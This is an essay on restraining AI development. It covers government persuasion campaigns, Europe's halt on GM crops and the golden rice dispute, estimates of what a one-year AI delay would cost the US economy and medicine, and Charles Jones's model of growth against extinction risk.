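The companies are more exposed to public opinion when they need permission to build. Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that total was delayed rather than blocked, and residents tend to complain about electricity bills, water and noise rather than the risk of human extinction from AI. Still, a county board can refuse a permit, whereas a national poll has no binding effect. Opponents of genetically modified crops had similar success when they won over regulators and food companies.

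### Whether a government should do this

Many people would see a government campaign against AI research as propaganda, with some justification. The government would be using taxpayers' money to change their minds on a disputed question, and could then cite the change as a mandate for its policy. Such a campaign can also become deceptive. The managers of the anti-drug campaign sent television stations ready-made news reports that didn't tell viewers who had produced them, and in 2005 Congress's auditors ruled that this was illegal covert propaganda.

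Supporters usually reply that governments have a duty to warn people about serious dangers, as the US surgeon general did about smoking in 1964. They can add that voters can't consent to a risk they haven't heard of, and that open persuasion is more democratic than passing a criminal law few people understand. I find this convincing for a signed advertisement that gives the evidence and admits that experts disagree. But the comparison with smoking is limited, because by 1964 scientists had years of data on people who had died of lung cancer, and no similar data exist for superintelligence.

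Critics also worry that a campaign would exaggerate. *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussing present dangers instead. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. That justifies talking about a small risk of extinction, but not describing the risk as large. An advertising agency that needs to hold people's attention for 30 seconds will be tempted to exaggerate it.

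The experiments offer some reassurance about *Nature*'s other concern, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In one of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the next experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is about individuals and leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention, which are limited and have to be divided between the two problems.

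A campaign could attract money to AI by convincing investors that the technology is very powerful, as might a funding cut made out of fear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that warnings have had this effect so far, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. That seems right, but a government has more credibility with investors than a philosopher who warns about AI, so an official campaign might have this effect.

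Warning of a disaster that doesn't come could damage public trust in the government. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If that estimate is correct, a government that warns of catastrophe will look foolish 19 times out of 20. It will also look foolish if the warning works, because the public can't tell a disaster that was prevented from one that was never going to happen. Giving the probability in the advertisement would protect the government's reputation somewhat, but would make the advertisement less frightening.

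The most concrete harm is that frightened people may refuse AI that would help them. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it. At those rates, if a campaign led 5 percent of a million women to insist on a reading without AI, doctors would miss about 70 cancers or find them later.

It is uncertain whether a warning about superintelligence would have that effect. Hou and colleagues asked readers before and after the packet whether they would prefer an AI system to a human doctor, but the answers didn't settle whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind. A careful campaign could say that using AI to read mammograms is fine but building superintelligence isn't, and some viewers would remember both points.

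## Public opposition to genetically modified crops and its cost

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed in a laboratory, usually by adding genes from another species. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. In Europe much of the public turned against them, and the European Union approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. The number of European field trials fell by about three quarters within a few years, although no EU law banned the research and no government had run a campaign against GM crops like those against drugs and smoking.

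### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Companies needed EU approval to sell a GM crop in Europe. Nine crops received it from 1994 to 1998, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, which sides with the biotechnology companies. In February 1997 Austria banned one of the nine, a type of maize. Five other countries, including France and Germany, then banned approved crops too, and the European Commission declined to challenge the bans, as the US Trade Representative complained in *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006). Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 several governments announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food.

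A World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had a general moratorium on GM products in effect in August 2003 (InforMEA), though the European Commission maintained that there had never been a ban on safe GM products (CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*). The panel objected to the delay and did not rule on whether the crops were safe. By the time it reported in 2006, the EU had approved imports of a GM sweetcorn, its first new approval in almost six years (Reuters' *EU prepares for bruising WTO ruling in biotech case*).

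Food scares unrelated to GM crops helped turn Europeans against them. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* lists mad cow disease (BSE), dioxin, foot-and-mouth disease and bird flu. Only BSE came early enough to help start the halt. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, British ministers announced that BSE had probably infected people. The first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe later that year, when the public had little trust in official assurances about food.

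Campaigners such as Greenpeace directed this distrust at GM crops, and retailers gave in quickly. Two British supermarket chains had sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste since 1996. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well, so many shoppers evidently didn't mind it at first. In 1998 a smaller chain, Iceland, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and within about a year most of its competitors had done the same. This cost them little because ordinary soya was easy to buy. A company that stopped using AI because its customers objected would probably lose much more.

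Only governments could stop the approvals, though. The same companies sold the same crops in the United States, where regulators kept approving them despite opposition from campaigners. Americans had not recently been through a BSE crisis, and no US state could hold up a national approval the way an EU member could. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences mattered.

### What happened to European research

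The halt applied only to sales, so scientists could still ask their national governments for permission to run field trials. But a company has little reason to pay for years of trials on a crop it can't sell. Trials notified to EU authorities fell from about 250 a year in the late 1990s to about 60 in 2002. In a survey by the EU's Joint Research Centre, about three in five companies said they had cancelled GM projects.

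Vandals stopped some of the remaining trials. Marcel Kuntz, a French biologist, counted about 80 attacks on trials run by universities and public institutes alone. At Colmar, in France, a public institute worked with a local group that included opponents of GM crops to plan a trial of GM grapevines. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines anyway, according to *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond*.

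The threat of vandalism was expensive too. In 2012 Rothamsted Research, in England, tested a wheat that gives off a chemical that aphids use as an alarm signal. *How to eat an idea* describes the campaign to "decontaminate" the field. Protecting the trial cost about three times as much as the research. The wheat had repelled aphids in the laboratory but failed to do so in the field. The scientists could not have learned this if activists had destroyed the trial.

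Some companies moved their GM work out of Europe. Syngenta shifted its GM research from England to North Carolina in 2004, and in 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business there from Germany, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. GM farming also moved abroad, and Europe imports the crops. The EU has authorised more than 60 types of GM crop for import, and European livestock eat a lot of GM soya from the Americas. Shops sell almost no food labelled as GM, but meat from these animals doesn't need a label.

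Much of the loss therefore fell on European science. American industry groups claimed that the halt cost US exporters $300 million a year (CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*). Even if that figure is right, the world lost less, because farmers elsewhere sold Europe the maize that Americans didn't.

### Golden rice

The most serious claim about lost benefits concerns golden rice. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, but rice plants make beta-carotene only in their leaves, not in the grain. In 1999 scientists added two genes that make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors wanted to give the technology to poor farmers for free.

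In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated what the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India. They assumed that India could have introduced it in 2002, used a pessimistic forecast of its health benefits from earlier research, and valued each healthy year of life at only $500. The long-run benefits still exceeded the known costs by $2.764 billion in present value, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

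Since the government didn't introduce the rice, Wesseler and Zilberman reasoned that it must have feared some further cost, such as environmental damage or lost votes. They inferred the size of that fear by comparing two choices:

value of approving now = N − G

value of waiting = q × N × h ÷ (h + μ)

Here N is the $2.764 billion and G is the feared cost. The government's probability q that the fear will turn out to be unfounded is set at 50 percent, and if it does, the government will approve the rice. It expects to find out in ten years on average, so h is 0.1 a year, and the discount rate μ is about 0.03. Waiting is then worth $1.067 billion. A government that compares this with approving the rice now will wait only if G is more than 2.764 − 1.067 = $1.697 billion, or about $199 million a year for ten years.

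That figure measures how worried the government must have been. The actual loss from a ten-year delay was $707 million, or about 1.4 million healthy years of life.

The model may also explain why delays can last so long. If the government expects an answer in one year instead of ten, waiting costs less, and a feared harm of about $1.42 billion is enough to justify it. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new doubt just before a decision. If the government agrees each time to wait another year, the delays can add up to a decade, even though it never decided to wait that long.

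### How well the estimate holds up

The calculation assumes that a finished crop was ready for India to approve in 2002, but none was. The first golden rice contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and a version with up to about 20 times as much arrived in 2005. The developers then chose one line for breeding, found in trials that it yielded less than ordinary rice, and switched to another. They didn't apply for permission to sell golden rice as food in the Philippines until February 2017. A government's failure to approve a crop isn't evidence that it fears the crop if nobody has applied for approval.

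Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders and that regulation caused some of the technical delay. Regulators assess each insertion of the genes separately, which is expensive, so the developers committed to one line at a time instead of testing many at once. This is a good point, but it can't explain why the first version contained so little beta-carotene.

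The same model gives a loss of about 760,000 healthy years of life if opposition and regulation account for only five of the ten years, and about 320,000 if they account for two. Opposition would probably have stopped the rice in India eventually, since the government put a GM aubergine on indefinite hold in 2010 after its regulators had cleared it.

The health benefits are uncertain too. About three quarters of them come from preventing permanent harm, mainly death and blindness. In early trials, vitamin A capsules appeared to cut child deaths by about 24 percent. A trial of a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a reduction of about 4 percent, which could have been due to chance. Critics doubt that all the children in that trial got their capsules, but if the smaller effect is right, the estimate for India may be several times too high.

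Families would also have to buy yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which willingness to eat it depended most on reliable information and whether shops sold it. That is encouraging, but people often don't buy things they said they would.

Finally, vitamin A capsules and fortified foods already existed, and the Philippines reduced vitamin A deficiency without golden rice. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite these programmes, and that golden rice would be cheaper. An earlier study estimated its cost in India at $3 to $19 per healthy year of life saved. At that price, it would be worth adding to the other programmes even if it worked much less well than its supporters hope.

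Opposition to golden rice therefore probably led to the loss of many healthy years of life, but 1.4 million is not a reliable estimate of how many. The loss after 2017 is easier to attribute to opposition, because by then a crop was ready for approval.

### Approval and reversal in the Philippines

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow golden rice commercially. Food regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already found it as safe as ordinary rice, according to *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines*. In October 2022 Greenpeace, a network of farmers and scientists called MASIPAG, and others asked the Supreme Court to stop both the rice and a GM aubergine. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), which revoked the rice's permit on 17 April 2024.

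The court cited conflicting scientific views and applied the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty counts in favour of protecting the environment. It did not find that golden rice was harmful. It also found that regulators were doing no independent monitoring, although their own rules required it and the permits had no expiry date. It held that the field-trial permit had been invalid from the start because a local biosafety committee had no elected local official when the developers applied.

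In August 2024 the court dropped a wider freeze on all new GM applications but kept the ban on growing golden rice (Inquirer). The developers appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, with the ban in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Filipino farmers grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

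The opponents' best argument is that nobody was checking whether GM crops caused problems, and that seed is hard to recall once it has spread among thousands of small farms. That is a good reason to order regulators to start monitoring, as the court did, but a weaker reason to stop the crop until they comply, given the assessments from other countries. The missing committee member is an even weaker reason, because an elected official's signature would not have made the rice any safer.

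Opponents also told regulators that the beta-carotene breaks down in storage, so farmers might have to vacuum-pack the rice. Such losses would reduce the rice's benefits but wouldn't make it dangerous. PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* argues for ecological farming by local communities instead. A more varied diet would supply many nutrients that golden rice lacks, but a court order against golden rice doesn't make vegetables cheaper, and the poorest families eat mostly rice because they can't afford much else.

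Greenpeace has long suspected that golden rice is a way for the industry to win acceptance for other GM crops, and some companies may well have that motive. Wesseler and Zilberman acknowledge that banning a whole class of products can make sense when it is very expensive to tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. But regulators had already assessed golden rice individually, so they could approve it without approving the rest.

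### Restraint after the evidence changed

A restriction can last without anybody defending it, as Italy's restriction on GM crops did. A 2005 law allowed GM planting only under official protocols for each species but set no deadline for writing them. Nineteen years later the agriculture ministry had approved none, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*. Italian scientists ran 300 field trials between 1992 and 2004 but started none in the next 20 years. Their last surviving trial, of cherry, olive and kiwi trees, ended in 2012. Ministers could keep the ban by doing nothing, but to end it they would have had to take responsibility for an unpopular decision.

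The EU as a whole was nearly as slow. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM crops are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Gene editing then made the old rules harder to justify, because it can change a plant's own DNA in ways that might also arise naturally, without adding DNA from another species. But in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with such new techniques fall under the 2001 GM law.

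The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules exempt some gene-edited plants from the GM law and reduce the risk assessment for others. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change in three decades. The rules take effect on 17 July 2028, 18 years after the Commission summarized the safety evidence and ten years after the court ruling. Breeders outside the EU are already selling, or are well advanced in developing, low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

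Some objections to GM crops were never about safety. People who worry that a few companies will own the patents on Europe's seeds can reasonably say that feeding studies don't address their concern, and the new law includes safeguards for farmers who save and replant seed. But the 2001 law regulated GM crops as a possible danger to health and the environment, and the evidence on those risks had been reassuring for years. The new rules cover only changes that use genes from the same species or a close relative, so golden rice, which has genes from maize and a soil bacterium, remains under the old rules.

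## What a year's delay in AI would cost

Wesseler and Zilberman could estimate the cost of delaying golden rice because it was one crop meant to treat one deficiency. AI has too many uses to value one by one, so most estimates start from its effect on the whole economy, and they differ by a factor of ten or more. Based on published productivity figures, a one-year halt to new frontier models would cost the United States roughly $80 billion to $800 billion in total, and a year without any use of AI would cost roughly $300 billion to $2.3 trillion. If AI transforms the economy as fast as some people in the industry expect, the losses would be many trillions of dollars.

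### Three restraints with different costs

Of the ways to restrain AI, halting new frontier models while leaving existing ones in use gives up the fewest benefits. Hospitals keep the tools they have, and companies can keep finding new uses for them. Barnett favours this approach because he thinks existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

A ban on all AI research would cost more because it would also stop work on small specialised models, such as those that forecast the weather, and on ways to run existing models more cheaply. Low estimates have training costs falling threefold a year. If running costs fell at that rate, a job that costs $9 today would cost $1 in two years, and many uses that are too expensive now would become worthwhile.

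A ban on using AI causes the greatest loss, because it takes away benefits people already have. A treaty could accidentally have the same effect if countries stopped trusting the devices that monitor each other's chips and switched the chips off, which Barnett suggests they might do.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that AI's benefits rise by $100 billion a year for ten years and then level off at $1 trillion a year. If a restraint delays the whole path by one year, people are $100 billion worse off in each of the ten years of the climb and no worse off after that. The total loss is $1 trillion. The shape of the climb makes no difference. If B(t) is the benefit in year t and the delay is T years, the loss is the area between the two paths:

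∫ [B(t) − B(t − T)] dt = T × yearly benefit at the plateau

Economists usually value money less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the $1 trillion loss is equivalent to about $850 billion today. If the benefits last forever, they are worth about $29 trillion at the same rate, so the delay costs about 3 percent of their value.

If the benefits are still rising, the total loss from a T-year delay up to any given date equals what AI would have produced in the T years before that date. The loss from a one-year delay in a fast-growing technology is therefore larger when measured up to a later date.

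A one-year pause in AI research could delay progress by more or less than a year. Companies can make up some of the lost time afterwards if they keep buying chips and planning experiments during the pause. But the delay could outlast the pause if researchers change careers, as some stem-cell scientists said they were doing in 2010.

By the same arithmetic, if a treatment would eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year, delaying it by a year leads to 100,000 more deaths. US agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million when they write safety rules, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), so this loss equals the $1 trillion above. But a richer society could later compensate people for a year of lower incomes, which it can't do for people who have died.

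### What AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated what consumers would lose if AI use were banned. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single payment, chosen at random between $1 and $500 for each person. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

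The median user would want only about $11 a month. About 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and they account for roughly half of the average. Some may depend on AI for their living, and others may have refused without much thought because the question was hypothetical. If AI were worth nothing to everyone who refused, the March total would fall to about $90 billion. The true figure could also be higher than $172 billion, because the calculation caps each person's valuation at $500.

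A halt to new models would leave these tools in place, so its cost depends on how much of the growth in their value comes from better models. Between July 2025 and March 2026, their yearly value rose by $56 billion. About $31 billion came from higher valuations per user, $20 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. If better models explain all of the increase in valuations, a freeze in July 2025 would have cost consumers about $37 billion a year by the following March. From March to July 2026, though, valuations fell slightly and the growth came from new users, who could have signed up for the old models.

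### Low and high estimates for the economy

The value to consumers leaves out most of what AI might do for businesses. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares forecasts by economists who used much the same formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy in tasks AI affects × portion of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu multiplied four inputs: the share of tasks exposed to AI (20 percent), the share of those that AI could do profitably within ten years (23 percent), the labor cost savings on those tasks (27 percent) and labor's share of costs (53.5 percent). This gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and got 6.8 percent. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but together they produce a tenfold difference.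 In an economy of about $31 trillion, the low forecast is worth about $205 billion a year by the end of the decade and the high one about $2.1 trillion. If the benefits then levelled off, delaying the whole path by one year would lose the same amounts in total.

Only part of that gain depends on new models. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast in which current tools save about 25 percent of labour costs on the tasks they help with, and better systems might eventually save 40 percent. If companies would use AI for the same tasks either way, better systems account for 15 of those 40 percentage points, or three eighths of the gain.

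| Restraint lasting one year | What it delays or stops | Low cost to the US | High cost to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new frontier models | Three eighths of the productivity gain | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| No AI research | Between three eighths of the gain and all of it | $80 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| No use of AI | The whole gain, plus a year of value to consumers | $300 billion | $2.3 trillion |

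These figures are rough. The three-eighths figure comes from a single forecast, and the bottom row includes some benefits twice because about half of the consumers surveyed also use AI for work. That row is also based on the assumption that a year without AI would set companies back a full year in learning to use it.

Anthropic's economists consider much larger effects possible. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and work out three scenarios. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the results in dollars:

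| Scenario | Tasks that use AI | US GDP in January 2030 | Gain from AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | None | $33.56 trillion | None | Not given |
| Modest | 4% | $34.10 trillion | $0.54 trillion | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | $36.34 trillion | $2.78 trillion | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | $44.44 trillion | $10.88 trillion | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. If growth is already that fast during 2029, AI adds roughly $8 trillion to output that year. A one-year delay to AI as a whole would then have cost about $8 trillion by January 2030, and the loss would still be growing quickly.

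In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because new AI abilities reach the economy only after long delays. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. If the US economy grew by 4.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, after ten years it would be about 27 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Delaying that extra growth by one year would still cost nearly $10 trillion over the decade.

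Existing models might deliver a good part of these gains. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates that current models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a Chinese report of a talk at Harvard. Over four years that would raise output per hour by about 7 percent, close to the 8.3 percent gain in GDP in the substantial scenario. So a freeze on new models might cost little if the substantial scenario is right, and a great deal if the extreme one is. McCrory's figure comes from tasks that people chose to bring to Anthropic's models, which are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

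The largest estimate concerns poorer countries. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models a scenario in which machines take over every task in rich economies within 15 years and growth there approaches 18 percent a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. The post estimates that shortening this lag by one year is worth $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of the world's annual output.

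The post also expresses that gain as 115 million lives, counting one life as equal to about 6,600 people having 1 percent more income for a year. These are not people who would otherwise die. The lag in the post comes from slow adoption, since a $50,000 robot that saves money in Seattle loses money where a worker earns $2,000 a year. A halt to research could also delay the gains, because full automation needs much better robots than anyone has built. But as the post acknowledges, most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, and if they are right, the figure is unrealistic.

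### Diagnosis and hurricane forecasts

Some of the most striking results are in medicine. Microsoft announced one in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents to act as a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a simulated patient, then asks questions and orders tests, taking their cost into account, before it settles on a diagnosis.

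Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, was right on 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians got 36 percent right when they could use textbooks and the internet, and 22 percent when they couldn't, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On emergency-department cases, the tool scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

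These gaps probably overstate what patients would gain. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors were not specialists working together, as they often would be on cases this hard. The simulation also didn't show whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A correct diagnosis saves a life only if the doctors would have missed it, a treatment exists and there is still time to give it.

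Suppose a million American patients a year have conditions this hard to diagnose. If the system raised accuracy in practice by 10 percentage points, and one in 50 of the extra correct diagnoses saved a life, it would save 2,000 lives a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, a year's delay in using the system would cost $20 billion. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should give a better idea of how much the system improves accuracy in practice.

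Existing models are enough to achieve this gain. Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are already on the market, according to a Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The remaining work is to test the system in hospitals and persuade doctors to use it. But much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to the same report, so a freeze a few years ago would have prevented it. A freeze today might likewise prevent a benefit that nobody has thought of yet.

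Google DeepMind's hurricane model can predict a storm's path further ahead than earlier models could with the same accuracy. The extra time helps officials decide whom to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools, so Americans already have most of this benefit and would lose it only if the government banned the use of such models.

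A halt to frontier models probably wouldn't stop further progress in hurricane forecasting either, though a ban on all AI research would. DeepMind trained GraphCast, an earlier weather model, on 32 chips in about four weeks, using well under 1 percent of the computing threshold in the Sanders bill.

### Slow adoption

The value consumers put on chatbots supports ITIF's claim that AI's benefits are already tangible. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on productivity across the economy has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity growth probably has other causes. Most firms use AI very little or not at all.

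Even where companies use AI, the gains can be modest. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer. Four uses of AI, including a chatbot that answers questions before a purchase, together raised sales by about $5 per consumer a year. Some of that money would probably have gone to other shops, so the gain to society is smaller.

Slow adoption can reduce the losses from a research halt in two ways. If companies take ten years to adopt each new model, a one-year halt causes no loss for the first ten years, and at a 3 percent discount rate a loss that far off counts for about a quarter less than the same loss today. If companies still have years of unused potential in the models they already own, they may hardly notice the lack of new ones. McCrory says that large companies must spend money on reorganising their data and their work before they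 see much benefit. Their own organisation limits what they gain from AI, and a research halt wouldn't make that worse.

This argument is weaker for scientific research, where a few thousand people can use a better model immediately. It also doesn't apply to a ban on using AI, which would stop the reorganisation too.

### Jobs, emissions and misuse

A delay postpones AI's harms along with its benefits, so its cost is the benefits lost minus the harms avoided. If AI would eventually do $1 trillion of good and $300 billion of damage a year, a year's delay would cost $700 billion.

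Job losses are the harm that economists have modelled most closely. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to about 45 percent. Since the economy is also about a third larger, workers as a group earn

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

of what the economy would have produced without AI, which is what they would have earned anyway. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that a falling share therefore doesn't have to mean falling pay. But it also means that the whole gain in that scenario goes to owners of capital. A year's delay would cost investors trillions and workers as a group almost nothing, and many of those who would have lost their jobs would gain another year of wages.

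Governments could change this by taxing the gains and sharing them, so that everyone would have a stake in avoiding delay. If they don't, lost GDP is a poor measure of how most people would fare. The conflict is smaller in the milder scenarios of Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, because wages there are flat or rising, depending on the industry, and unemployment stays within its historical range.

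AI also uses a lot of energy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models the resulting damage and the cost of reducing it. The expected loss is about 0.34 percent of consumption if AI's effect resembles that of earlier information technology, and 2.23 percent if it is as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Both figures already assume a carbon policy and some help from AI in adapting to a warmer climate. The loss is large, but the growth that causes it is also large.

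The harm from misuse is harder to subtract because nobody seems to have a comparable total for AI-assisted scams, cyberattacks and other misuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out harms such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise, and Brown notes that Anthropic's scenarios exclude catastrophic risks, including extinction. All the dollar estimates above are therefore closer to gross benefits than net benefits.

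### Medical losses that nobody sees

People who oppose a slowdown often argue that patients die when medical progress is slow, but nobody can identify those who would have lived if a better AI system had arrived a year earlier. When an AI system misses a tumour, the patient can sue and reporters can write about it. Officials therefore feel more pressure to prevent deaths from AI errors than deaths from delay.

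There is good evidence that such losses happen. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues showed that eight trials with 2,432 patients had established by 1973 that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, reduced deaths after heart attacks. Another 25 trials through 1988, with more than 34,000 patients, barely changed the estimated benefit. Most doctors didn't use the drug routinely until the late 1980s. Many people died in the meantime who would have lived, and hardly anyone attributed their deaths to the delay.

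The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence in 2026. To the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds it, he replied that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people are already dying of age and disease. The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expect rapid AI progress to bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate, and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. If a ten-year gain in lifespan reached the United States one year late, the roughly three million Americans who die each year would miss it, losing about 30 million years of life in total.

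That figure depends on progress that may not happen, and a year's halt to AI research might delay that progress by less than a year. A new drug typically takes more than ten years to develop, and clinical trials take up much of that time. If AI cut the search for a promising molecule from two years to one, patients would still have to wait for the trials. AI might also shorten the trials by choosing better candidates or finding suitable volunteers, but a study that measures five-year survival would still take at least five years.

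The streptokinase case is also an example of slow adoption, since patients could have had the drug 15 years earlier without any further research. The same may be true of much medical AI today. A government that halted frontier models could prevent some of the resulting deaths by paying hospitals to test and adopt the systems they can already buy.

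## Charles Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

Estimates of the benefits lost to a year's delay leave out the main reason for delaying, the chance that AI kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed that risk against economic growth. He calculated how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer each year but might also wipe them out. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money stops mattering to people. On one common assumption, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while on another it should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent.

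### When to switch the AI off

Suppose that AI raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) at a rate g each year, and that each year of running it carries a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it and then switches it off for good. Survivors keep their higher consumption forever, but it no longer grows. After T years,

consumption = starting consumption × e^(gT)

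chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Comparing the two requires a value for staying alive. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The ratio is well above one because people value the money that buys food and shelter far more than the last few thousand dollars they spend.

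Now take g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent. One more year of AI gives everybody an extra 10 percent of a year's consumption in every future year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years. Each is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, and society should keep going. If v is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, the rule is to stop when

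δ × v = g, or v = g ÷ δ

Calculus gives the same rule. Expected well-being is e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c. Expected well-being is highest when g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c). Since v is u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)), this means g = δ × v. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Here g ÷ δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. The value of v rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying.

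### How quickly extra money stops mattering

Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. If today's consumption is 1, then

u = 6 + ln c

and v is equal to u. For v to reach 10, ln c has to reach 4, which means consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. US income per person, by comparison, has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

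When γ is 2,

u = 7 − 1/c

Well-being is still 6 today, but it can never exceed 7, no matter how rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96 percent.

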